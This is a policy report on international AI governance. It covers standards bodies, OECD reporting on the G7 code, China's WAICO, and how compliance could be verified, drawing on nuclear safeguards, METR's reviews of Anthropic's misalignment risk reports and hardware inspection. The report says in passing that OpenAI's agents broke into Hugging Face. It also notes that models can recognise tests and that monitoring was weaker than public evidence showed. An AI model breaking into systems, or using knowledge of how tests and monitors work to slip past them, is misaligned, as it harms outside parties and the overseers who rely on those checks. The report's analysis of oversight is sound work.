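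AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained a certificate for four services in November 2024, and its auditors found no problems when they returned a year later. The four include Textract, which reads text from scanned documents, and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, including some of the most capable, from several developers. The same certificate can cover both because it concerns how Amazon manages its services, so it does not show what any of those models can do.

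The standard contains no test that a model must pass. Each organization decides how much risk it will accept, and the auditor checks whether its management system meets the standard's requirements and whether staff follow it. In principle, a company could earn a certificate and still release a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, provided it had assessed the risk and recorded the decision. A certificate is useful to a customer who wants to know whether a supplier has thought about risk, but it is poor evidence of safety.

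The EU's Joint Research Centre reached a similar view in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* observes that ISO and IEC's work mostly protects the aims of the organization using AI, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, ISO/IEC 42001 cannot serve as the quality management system the Act requires because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

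The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies to write their own standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. Once the Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching requirements, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Companies thus have a strong reason to follow the standards, even though they are voluntary. But the ten subjects concern high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a separate voluntary code.

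ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves, not just how organizations manage them. National bodies could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026, according to *International Standards on AI*, a page by OIML, the international organization for weights and measures law.

### The ITU and the Seoul Statement

The ITU's own AI standards mostly concern networks and media. One from 2019 describes how to build machine learning into 5G and later mobile networks. The ITU also ran a group with the World Health Organization on how to evaluate health AI, and it works with ISO and IEC on detecting deepfakes and tracing where images and video came from. These subjects suit a telecommunications agency, but none of this work addresses whether a frontier model is safe.

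The ITU also has a credibility problem with some companies. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, cites criticism that the ITU's loose procedures let in weak or politically motivated proposals and led several important participants, including major American companies, to leave. Giving the ITU a wider AI mandate would not by itself bring them back.

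ISO, IEC and the ITU do coordinate. At a summit in December 2025 they issued the Seoul Statement. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), a notice from the American member of ISO, lists its four commitments. The three bodies promised to consider the social side of AI when they write standards, to study how standards and human rights affect each other, to involve a wider range of people, and to work with companies on training. They did not promise a particular standard, set a deadline or divide the work among themselves.

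The three bodies proposed a shared database in October 2024, after governments had called for an exchange of information about AI standards in the Global Digital Compact. The resulting database, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, lists more than 870 standards and related publications, some of them still drafts. Two US-based engineering bodies, IEEE and the IETF, also contribute. Users can search by industry and by the AI's task.

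The database helps regulators and small companies find existing standards, and it may show standards bodies where their work overlaps. It does not rank the standards or resolve contradictions between them. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, it also does not hold the texts, so users often follow a link to a page that sells the standard. ISO and IEC depend on those sales for part of their income, but some of the people the Seoul Statement promised to include cannot afford the standards.

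### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's code of conduct applies more directly to frontier AI, because governments wrote it for organizations that develop advanced systems. Under the code, these organizations should find and reduce risks before and after release, report what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

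The OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing among the subjects. The questionnaire also covers security, internal governance and ways to mark AI-generated content.

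Nineteen organizations filed in the first round. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Some organizations filed in both years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice, and Amazon once. No Chinese developer has reported. Ten French organizations filed in 2026, when France chaired the G7, but Mistral, the best-known French developer of large models, was not among them.

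The list has also become more varied and includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. This was partly deliberate, since the OECD (2026) released a shorter questionnaire in May 2026 to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI without developing it. More reports of this kind may spread good habits, but they add nothing to what outsiders know about frontier models.

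Nobody checks the answers companies submit. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that listing a company neither endorses it nor certifies that it follows the code. Companies must also leave out confidential information, which probably excludes much of what an independent assessor would want to see. OpenAI's second report appeared in October 2026, less than three months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the rules let OpenAI decide how much to disclose about the incident.

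The reports still have some value because journalists, customers and former employees can compare a company's published answers with its behavior. A company that has publicly described a procedure will also find it awkward to admit that the procedure does not exist. The OECD analyzes the reports together and will use those that arrived by 1 September 2026 in its next review, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

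### Help for governments

Governments need help too, since many are writing AI policies with few specialists. The OECD runs an online observatory for them, with a policy database covering more than 80 jurisdictions and organizations and a catalogue of tools for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy. It is also preparing a policy toolkit with countries outside GPAI. Officials can use these resources to see how others have handled a problem before drafting a rule, but not to learn which policies worked.

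UNESCO works with individual countries through readiness assessments, in which it and the government examine the country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure, and then recommend changes. Chile was the first country to finish. A consulting firm completed the Chilean assessment in four phases and in less than a year, according to Indice Latam, a Latin American AI index. About 50 countries were using the method at that stage, 14 of them in Latin America. Bangladesh published its report in November 2025. India followed in February 2026 after consulting more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

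That is wide coverage for a voluntary program, and India has one of the world's largest technology industries. But the number of assessments is a weak measure of success, because a country can complete one without changing anything.

Within the UN, UNESCO's assessment also competes with one run by the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports that the agency had completed its assessment in 26 countries by July 2026 and had ten more under way. The two agencies cooperate in places, and UNDP hosts the Bangladesh report. But a small ministry could still end up answering similar questions twice, which is the kind of duplication that advocates of consolidation have in mind.

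### Where frontier AI falls through

SC 42 had published more than forty standards by June 2026 and was working on about fifty more. None of their titles in ISO's catalogue is about frontier AI. The closest are four drafts, which cover red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), the risks of generative AI, assessing the quality of text generators, and the data that an incident report should contain. Three had only just begun the preparatory stage, so on the usual timetable their final texts are more than a year away.

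The committee does have a general standard on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares such standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta to find out how well the standards fit frontier models. A safety framework is a document in which a developer names dangerous abilities and says what it will do if a model develops them.

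They found that the companies' frameworks contain specific triggers for action, and some provide for incident reports and outside testing, which the general standards rarely cover. But the companies often fail to explain why they chose particular thresholds, or how a test score translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards have a mature method for both, but they were written for earlier kinds of AI, and committees update them too slowly.

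Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the two approaches. A developer would have to justify each threshold, tie it to a level of risk, and decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, whether with stronger safeguards, a delayed release or an end to development.

A similar American project has begun. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts in June to help write a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, including cyber and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports the project. The result will be a national standard, but ANSI could later propose it to SC 42. Other countries would then negotiate over an American text that the developers helped to shape.

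The 2024 policy paper on safety institutes offers a way to balance that influence. Its argument is that the institutes employ people who test frontier models, which most national standards bodies do not, and that they answer to governments and not to companies. They also already work with one another. The paper compares three settings in which they could help write standards:

| Who writes the standards | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | A suitable subject |
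|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of like-minded governments | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO and IEC, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The paper's ratings are subjective, but the trade-off is real. A small group can agree on a threshold quickly, but China may then ignore it. SC 42 includes China but could take three years. The paper suggests combining the settings by having a small group draft a text and later submit it to ISO and IEC.

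Some of this has begun. A small group quickly wrote the evaluation network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests and could submit it to ISO. Singapore, which led one of the network's joint exercises, has proposed an ISO standard for testing generative AI. Most institutes, however, have no mandate to write standards, and they can take part in ISO only through their national bodies because each country has only one seat.

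### How the work scores on the five tests

ISO and IEC come closest to performing the standard-setting function. Their members have authorized them to write AI standards, and both the United States and China vote. Their access to information is weaker, because their AI committee, SC 42, depends on what company experts choose to bring and has no right to a developer's test results. The committee has a large capacity but works slowly, and its members know less about frontier models than the institutes do. Companies seek certificates, but there is no clear case of a developer changing or delaying a frontier model because of an ISO/IEC standard. The grade is "partly performed", though ISO and IEC have barely begun to perform the function for frontier risks.

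Helping apply standards is also "partly performed". The OECD has a mandate from the G7 and reports from several leading American developers, but none from Chinese developers, and it sees only what companies write about themselves. UNESCO reaches many more countries, but it assesses governments, not developers. Ho and colleagues found no international effort of this kind in 2023. The OECD and UNESCO built what exists now under mandates that their members had already given them or could extend without a treaty.

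## Who widens access to AI

Before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity building above safety. In 2023, Ho and colleagues divided capacity building into two functions, developing frontier AI jointly and giving more countries access to it, and found no international effort on either. Several bodies now work on access with small budgets, but governments still have no joint program to build frontier AI.

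### Joint development

No international body trains frontier models or has a mandate to do so. People who want one often point to CERN, the physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that none would build alone. Ho and colleagues outlined an AI version in which governments and companies would jointly develop or acquire frontier systems and spread the benefits to countries that lack them.

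A joint AI laboratory modeled on CERN might have to withhold its best models to prevent misuse, whereas CERN's physicists publish their results. Some members would then have paid for a system they could use only on the laboratory's terms. Governments without a leading developer would also have to raise billions of dollars, and then more for the next model. Governments that already host a leading developer have little reason to share its lead.

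Smaller joint projects include OpenEuroLLM, a group of about twenty European research institutes, companies and computing centers that began work in 2025 on open models for European languages. It may serve languages that large companies neglect, but its budget of about €37 million is far too small for a frontier model. Joint development of frontier AI is classed as "not performed".

This gap may matter less than it did in 2023, because anyone can now download strong open models, many of them Chinese. A ministry that runs such a model on its own computers depends less on others than it would as a junior partner in a joint laboratory. It still needs chips, electricity and engineers, so the other function, widening access, matters more to most countries.

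### Programs without a fund

The ITU has run the AI for Good program since 2017 with more than forty other UN bodies. The program's summit in Geneva brings together thousands of people, including officials looking for AI tools and developers who offer them. The program also offers online courses and competitions. The ITU's members include both the United States and China, but it has no large budget for computing power, and summit attendance is a poor measure of how many people gained the use of AI. The ITU estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people still lacked even internet access.

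Similarly, a government can learn from readiness assessments by UNESCO and the UN Development Programme that it needs a data center, but neither agency will pay for one.

In 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body proposed a global fund to widen access to AI. Governments, companies and foundations would have contributed money or equipment to provide shared computing power, data sets, and places to test models. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members instead asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity. He proposed a Global Fund on AI, and at the AI summit in India in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion. In July, the UN's scientific panel still treated the fund as a proposal.

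Even if the fund reached its full target of $3 billion, an equal split among about 130 developing countries would give each roughly $23 million. That might pay for a training program and a small computing cluster, but not for the staff and electricity to run the cluster for long. A new organization would not solve this problem, because an existing UN agency or development bank could manage the fund if donors paid into it.

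According to Xinhua, participants at the Barbados summit in November 2026 proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Mottley wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

Sharing a computing cluster makes sense for small states, since one that is too large for a single island might serve a dozen. Users of a regional pool could run open models, adapt them to local languages, or test models before a government bought them. The participants' proposal, as Xinhua reported it, did not include a budget, a site or an operator. The pool would also depend on the countries that control chip exports, and its members would have to agree on whose work goes first. Caribbean states could try this through a regional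 body they already have.

### China's proposal and an early assessment

China has instead founded an organization, WAICO, which it proposed on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television. For a year, WAICO was the best available test of whether states would join a new AI body.

In June 2026, a month before states signed an agreement, Guey and colleagues scored the proposal and fourteen other arrangements for breadth of membership and machinery. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they declared no competing interests.

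To calculate their orientation index, the researchers scored a text's emphasis on each principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. A positive total means that the text leans toward sovereignty and development, and a negative total means that it leans toward rights and safety. They separately scored the emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries from 0 to 2. The table shows ten of the fifteen cases.

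| Arrangement | Who may join | Orientation | Emphasis on closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 |
| Statement by BRICS, a group of emerging economies | Members of the group | +2.0 | 2 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Any state | +1.5 | 2 |
| African Union AI strategy | States in the region | +1.5 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 2 |
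| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0 | 2 |
| GPAI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 1 |
| OECD principles | States that meet a standard of capability | −1.0 | 0 |
| Evaluation network | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 0 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that no existing multilateral body combined membership open to any state, no test of political values, and a focus on development. The only existing initiative that did was China's from 2023, which is a declaration, not an organization.

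The finding is narrow. UNESCO's Recommendation is open to every state and has the highest score for closing the gap. On the index, it is half a point below China's initiative, the smallest difference the scoring allows. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that stressed all five as strongly as possible would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's text differs mainly in its grounding in human rights, and whether that should count as a test of values is a political question that scoring can't settle.

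The ITU is another awkward case, because it is open to all states and has long worked on the digital divide. Guey and colleagues did not score it. They replied that it is a technical agency and that their claim concerns general AI governance organizations. The reply is fair, but it means that China found room for a particular political kind of organization rather than a task that everyone else had ignored.

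The researchers acknowledged a weakness in their comparison. They assessed WAICO from its founding statements, whereas several of the other bodies had negotiated legal texts. Governments can promise more in a launch announcement than they would accept in a negotiated text. To limit the distortion, they took each body's orientation from its own statement of purpose and scored its machinery separately. They also chose their two main scales, openness and orientation, in advance, so their method could not have revealed that some other division mattered more.

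### The agreement

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) confirms that representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, the organization's seat. The ministry calls the organization an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the ceremony.

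In June, Guey and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew who would pay for the organization, who would decide, or how it could be open to everyone and still make effective rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, answers the first two questions in his article-by-article account of the agreement.

Members will pay annual contributions on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus one for the least developed. The organization may also earn money from its projects and, if its members approve, accept gifts from other governments, companies and individuals. Contributors must not distort its aims, but that condition will be hard to enforce if a large share of the money comes from AI companies that hope to sell to members.

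A council of all members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. The council must try to reach consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes could then be enough. Guey and colleagues had given the proposal one point out of five for machinery. The agreement now provides on paper for all five things they counted, although the council still has to adopt financial rules and set contributions. No other universal arrangement in their set provides for all five.

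The organization's functions, as Magliveras summarizes them, are to:

- match members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- help members build capacity;
- align development strategies, rules and technical standards;
- support scientific cooperation and open-source AI;
- promote global governance in line with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organizations.

The organization's functions do not include verification or emergency coordination. One of its purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but its functions do not give it inspectors, a right to see models or a system for reporting incidents. It is allowed to work only on civilian AI. CCTV (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported after the signing that membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on countries' AI development or affect their cooperation with others. That promise probably made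 it easier for countries to sign, and would make inspections hard to add later. The council could in principle create a technical subsidiary body, but members have shown no sign of wanting one to check on them.

The organization was still not operating in November. The agreement enters into force after three countries ratify it. Chinese lawmakers voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to the broadcaster Vesti (2026). Once Russia has formally notified China, only one more country will be needed. Magliveras warns that with so low a threshold, the organization could begin with three members and lose its purpose if the other signatories were slow to follow.

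### Who joined

Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC lists 37 members: sixteen in Asia (where it counts Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Xinhua reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number at 38 by 9 November. Ten of the original 29 signatories were African, so the participants in the Brookings discussion who thought few African countries had signed were mistaken.

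SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. But China is the only member with several leading AI developers. The United States has not joined.

The early evidence supports three predictions by Guey and colleagues. They expected most members to be developing countries, and most are. They expected no political condition for joining, and Magliveras found none, although the council must approve each application. They also expected little overlap with GPAI, and only a few countries, such as Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both.

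The members' other choices fit less well with the researchers' broader claim that a second pole is forming. Kenya belongs to the evaluation network, and both Kenya and South Africa signed September's call for control of frontier AI models. These governments seem to be taking help where they can find it rather than choosing a side. Guey and colleagues thought WAICO would most likely become a place where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. Its members could do that and still belong to other bodies.

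How much help members will get is unclear. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about eight places a year for each of roughly 130 developing countries, and China could have offered them without founding an organization. Matching supply with demand may have larger effects, since members could find equipment and services that Western companies do not offer them on affordable terms. But China would be the main supplier, and SESEC asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese standards by default. Support for open-source AI would somewhat reduce members' dependence on China, since suppliers cannot take back a model once it has been downloaded.

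### How access scores on the five tests

Existing bodies do best on mandate and coverage. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme are all allowed to help countries build AI capacity, and the ITU includes both the United States and China. These bodies can also get the information they need more easily than they could for testing models, because governments that want help have a reason to describe what they lack.

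These bodies can train officials and assess needs, but none has the money or chips to give most countries regular use of advanced AI. Their effect is hard to see because companies that sell cheap services or release open models have probably widened access more than any international program. Widening access is therefore a "partly performed" function.

WAICO does not change the grade yet. Its agreement would give it a mandate, but it fails on coverage without the United States, and it has no record to judge its capacity or effect by. Its quick founding is weak evidence that governments could create an inspectorate as fast, because WAICO's members, including China, gave up very little and would have to give up much more under inspections.

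## Who could verify compliance

Most governments that have joined AI bodies have not had to accept inspections. Verification would change that, because it means using evidence beyond a party's own word to check that it keeps an agreed rule. Governments first agree on a rule precise enough to tell when someone has broken it. Each party then declares what it has that falls under the rule. Inspectors get access to it, measure it, and judge whether the party has kept the rule. They report to the other parties, who decide what to do. An arrangement that skips a step can still be useful, but other states have to take that step on trust.

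### How nuclear inspectors do it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out all six steps. The rule comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, on their nuclear material. To make the promise measurable, the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. If that much goes missing in a form close to weapons use, inspectors aim to notice within about a month.

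Each state declares its stock of nuclear material and the design of its plants, and then reports every change. Inspectors have a legal right to visit the plants, where they install cameras and seals that show tampering. Their measurements work like bookkeeping. About once a year the plant's operator takes stock, and the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

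If a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200, ships 180 and closes with 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The difference is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors check whether measurement error can explain it. They also weigh items themselves and send samples to the agency's laboratories. Bookkeeping alone is not enough at a very large plant. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency wants to be able to detect. Inspectors there rely more heavily on cameras, seals and their own presence.

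The agency's staff report their conclusions to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel in a single round, but the inspectors' samples indicated several rounds. North Korea then refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments more than a decade's warning, but verification can only provide warning, and those governments still had to find an effective response.

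The International Atomic Energy Agency learned the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program only after the 1991 Gulf War, because its inspectors had concentrated on what Iraq declared. Governments responded in 1997 with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. It gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples to look for undeclared nuclear work.

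The nuclear inspection system would be hard to copy for AI. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept safeguards only on civilian facilities they offer for inspection, whereas an AI inspectorate would be pointless unless it began with the strongest powers. Plutonium is also easier to judge than an AI model because its properties are the same in every country, while a model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or removes its safeguards.

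### The nearest equivalents in AI

Four arrangements cover parts of the same sequence for AI. The table shows how far each one gets.

| Step | Company self-reports | Private certification | National testing | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | G7 code, voluntary | ISO/IEC 42001, voluntary | None in most countries | AI Act, binding in the EU |
| Declaration | The company's own answers | The company's own records | Whatever the company offers | Required notice of the largest models |
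| Access | None | Records and staff | By the company's consent | A legal right to documents and models |
| Measurement | None | Checks on management, not on models | Tests of abilities and safeguards | Tests by the Office or experts it appoints |
| Finding | None | A certificate from an auditor the company pays | The institute's opinion | A legal decision, with fines |
| Report | Published unchecked | The company can advertise it | At the institute's discretion | To EU countries, with some public information |

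Company self-reports and private certification do not include outside testing of models. National institutes test models, but they have no rule to check them against and no right of entry.

American companies have recently promised more outside checking. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord that President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for each company that trains frontier models to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. It creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Each company would hire its own auditor, who would report to the company's board instead of a government.

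An auditor that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the US government accredit AI auditors and that a neutral clearinghouse assign them to companies, with industry fees paying for the work. This would fix that weakness, but the system would still be American, and other governments would have no say in choosing the auditors and no access to their findings.

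The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations in training. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Office can demand documents, and if these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

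These powers cover models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model for internal use may fall outside them. The law also exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, and it doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before a release. The Commission checks whether companies follow EU law, not whether states keep their agreements with each other, and its confidentiality rules limit what it could tell the US or Chinese government. But the Office has shown, at least on paper, that a government can write rights of access to frontier models into law and that foreign companies accept those rights as a condition of selling in the EU.

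### What an invited checker can find out

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has no legal powers. Its recent reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can learn when a company invites it in.

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed the August 2026 report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

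METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. METR could not put a limit on its uncertainty, as a nuclear inspector can by stating the possible size of measurement errors, and better access alone would not have made this possible.

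Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that much of the talk about verifying AI safety is premature because companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Tests are also weaker evidence when a model can recognize them, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for its own assessment.

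Access did make a difference, however. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR's reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a concern because AI that improves AI could advance faster than people can make it safe. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible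 that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

Readers cannot fully check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe them in general terms, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Any inspector will have this problem, since the evidence that best shows how dangerous a model is may also show a competitor how to build one. The IAEA also keeps companies' secrets, but its member states have agreed in advance to accept its staff's conclusions as a basis for action, and nobody has agreed to treat METR's conclusions that way.

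METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the case for very low risk in its February 2026 report. Neither this finding nor the one in November obliged Anthropic to do anything.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This last point undermines Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. But Gyges goes too far in treating METR as no check at all. An evaluator that publishes its doubts, as METR has done more than once, gives customers, journalists and regulators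 something to act on.

METR has also looked at several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. This is closer to what rivals would need, since each wants to know about the others, but a company that preferred not to know what METR would find could have stayed out.

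### A test before release

To see what is missing, suppose governments turned the 21 countries' request for mandatory testing into a rule that no developer may release a model above a capability threshold until an outside body has tested it. Suppose also that the threshold was the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to test a model to learn whether it is above the threshold. In practice the developer would do this and declare the result. A limit on computing power, like the EU's, is easier to apply because a developer can calculate how much a model will use before training begins. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it.

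The table shows who would perform each task if the rule took effect tomorrow and governments created nothing to go with it.

| Task | American model | The same model on sale in the EU | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the declaration | Nobody in particular; the company might tell the US government's testing center | The AI Office, if the model is large enough | China's internet regulator, which registers AI services offered to the public |
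| Run the outside test | An institute or private evaluator the company invites | The same evaluators, or the AI Office if it decides to check | A Chinese laboratory, or foreign institutes if the developer publishes the weights |
| Settle a dispute | The company, in effect | The Commission, subject to the EU courts | The Chinese government |
| Tell other states | Nobody has to | The Commission, within the EU | Nobody has to |

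The third task would cause the most trouble. Suppose the British institute found the American model above the threshold and the American institute found it below, perhaps because they used different software tools or allowed the model a different number of attempts. The evaluation network could help them compare methods, but it does not rule on results. The company could rely on the result it preferred and release the model, and other governments might learn of the disagreement from the press.

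A Chinese developer could face the same choice without foreign institutes seeing the model before release. They could test a model with public weights as soon as it appeared, but a finding that it was above the threshold would come too late to prevent the release.

So besides a laboratory, the rule would need one place to receive declarations from every country, a test that all parties had accepted beforehand, a panel to decide disputes, and a duty to notify the other parties before the release date. Governments could give these tasks to separate bodies, provided that each body had to act on what the others sent it.

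### Checks on chips and data centers

A rule on release depends on developers declaring their models. To find undeclared models, researchers have proposed inspecting the hardware used to train them. Developers train large models on thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count, and the chips need buildings and electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements through hardware.

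Verifying compliance would involve tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and making sure that declared chips do only what the agreement allows. Tracking new chips looks the most practical of the three because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center.

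Inspectors at a registered data center could check how its operators use the chips by measuring power use and network traffic, or by sealing cameras in place. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data, since chips training one large model together must exchange data constantly, far more than chips answering users' questions. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) includes such limits and continuous on-site verification.

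Inspectors could also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this method in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change to the copy without revealing its contents. Inspectors later choose a stretch of the training, repeat it on chips they trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. A developer who had trained on different data, or for longer than declared, would have trouble producing a matching record. Of the eight proposals, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

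The hardest part of verifying compliance is finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data center's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. They estimate that cooling equipment makes a large site easy to spot, but that the signs fade quickly as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100 chips | Continuous power | What an observer would see | Prospects of finding it |
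|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Satellites find most such sites |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor without other information |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none from outside |

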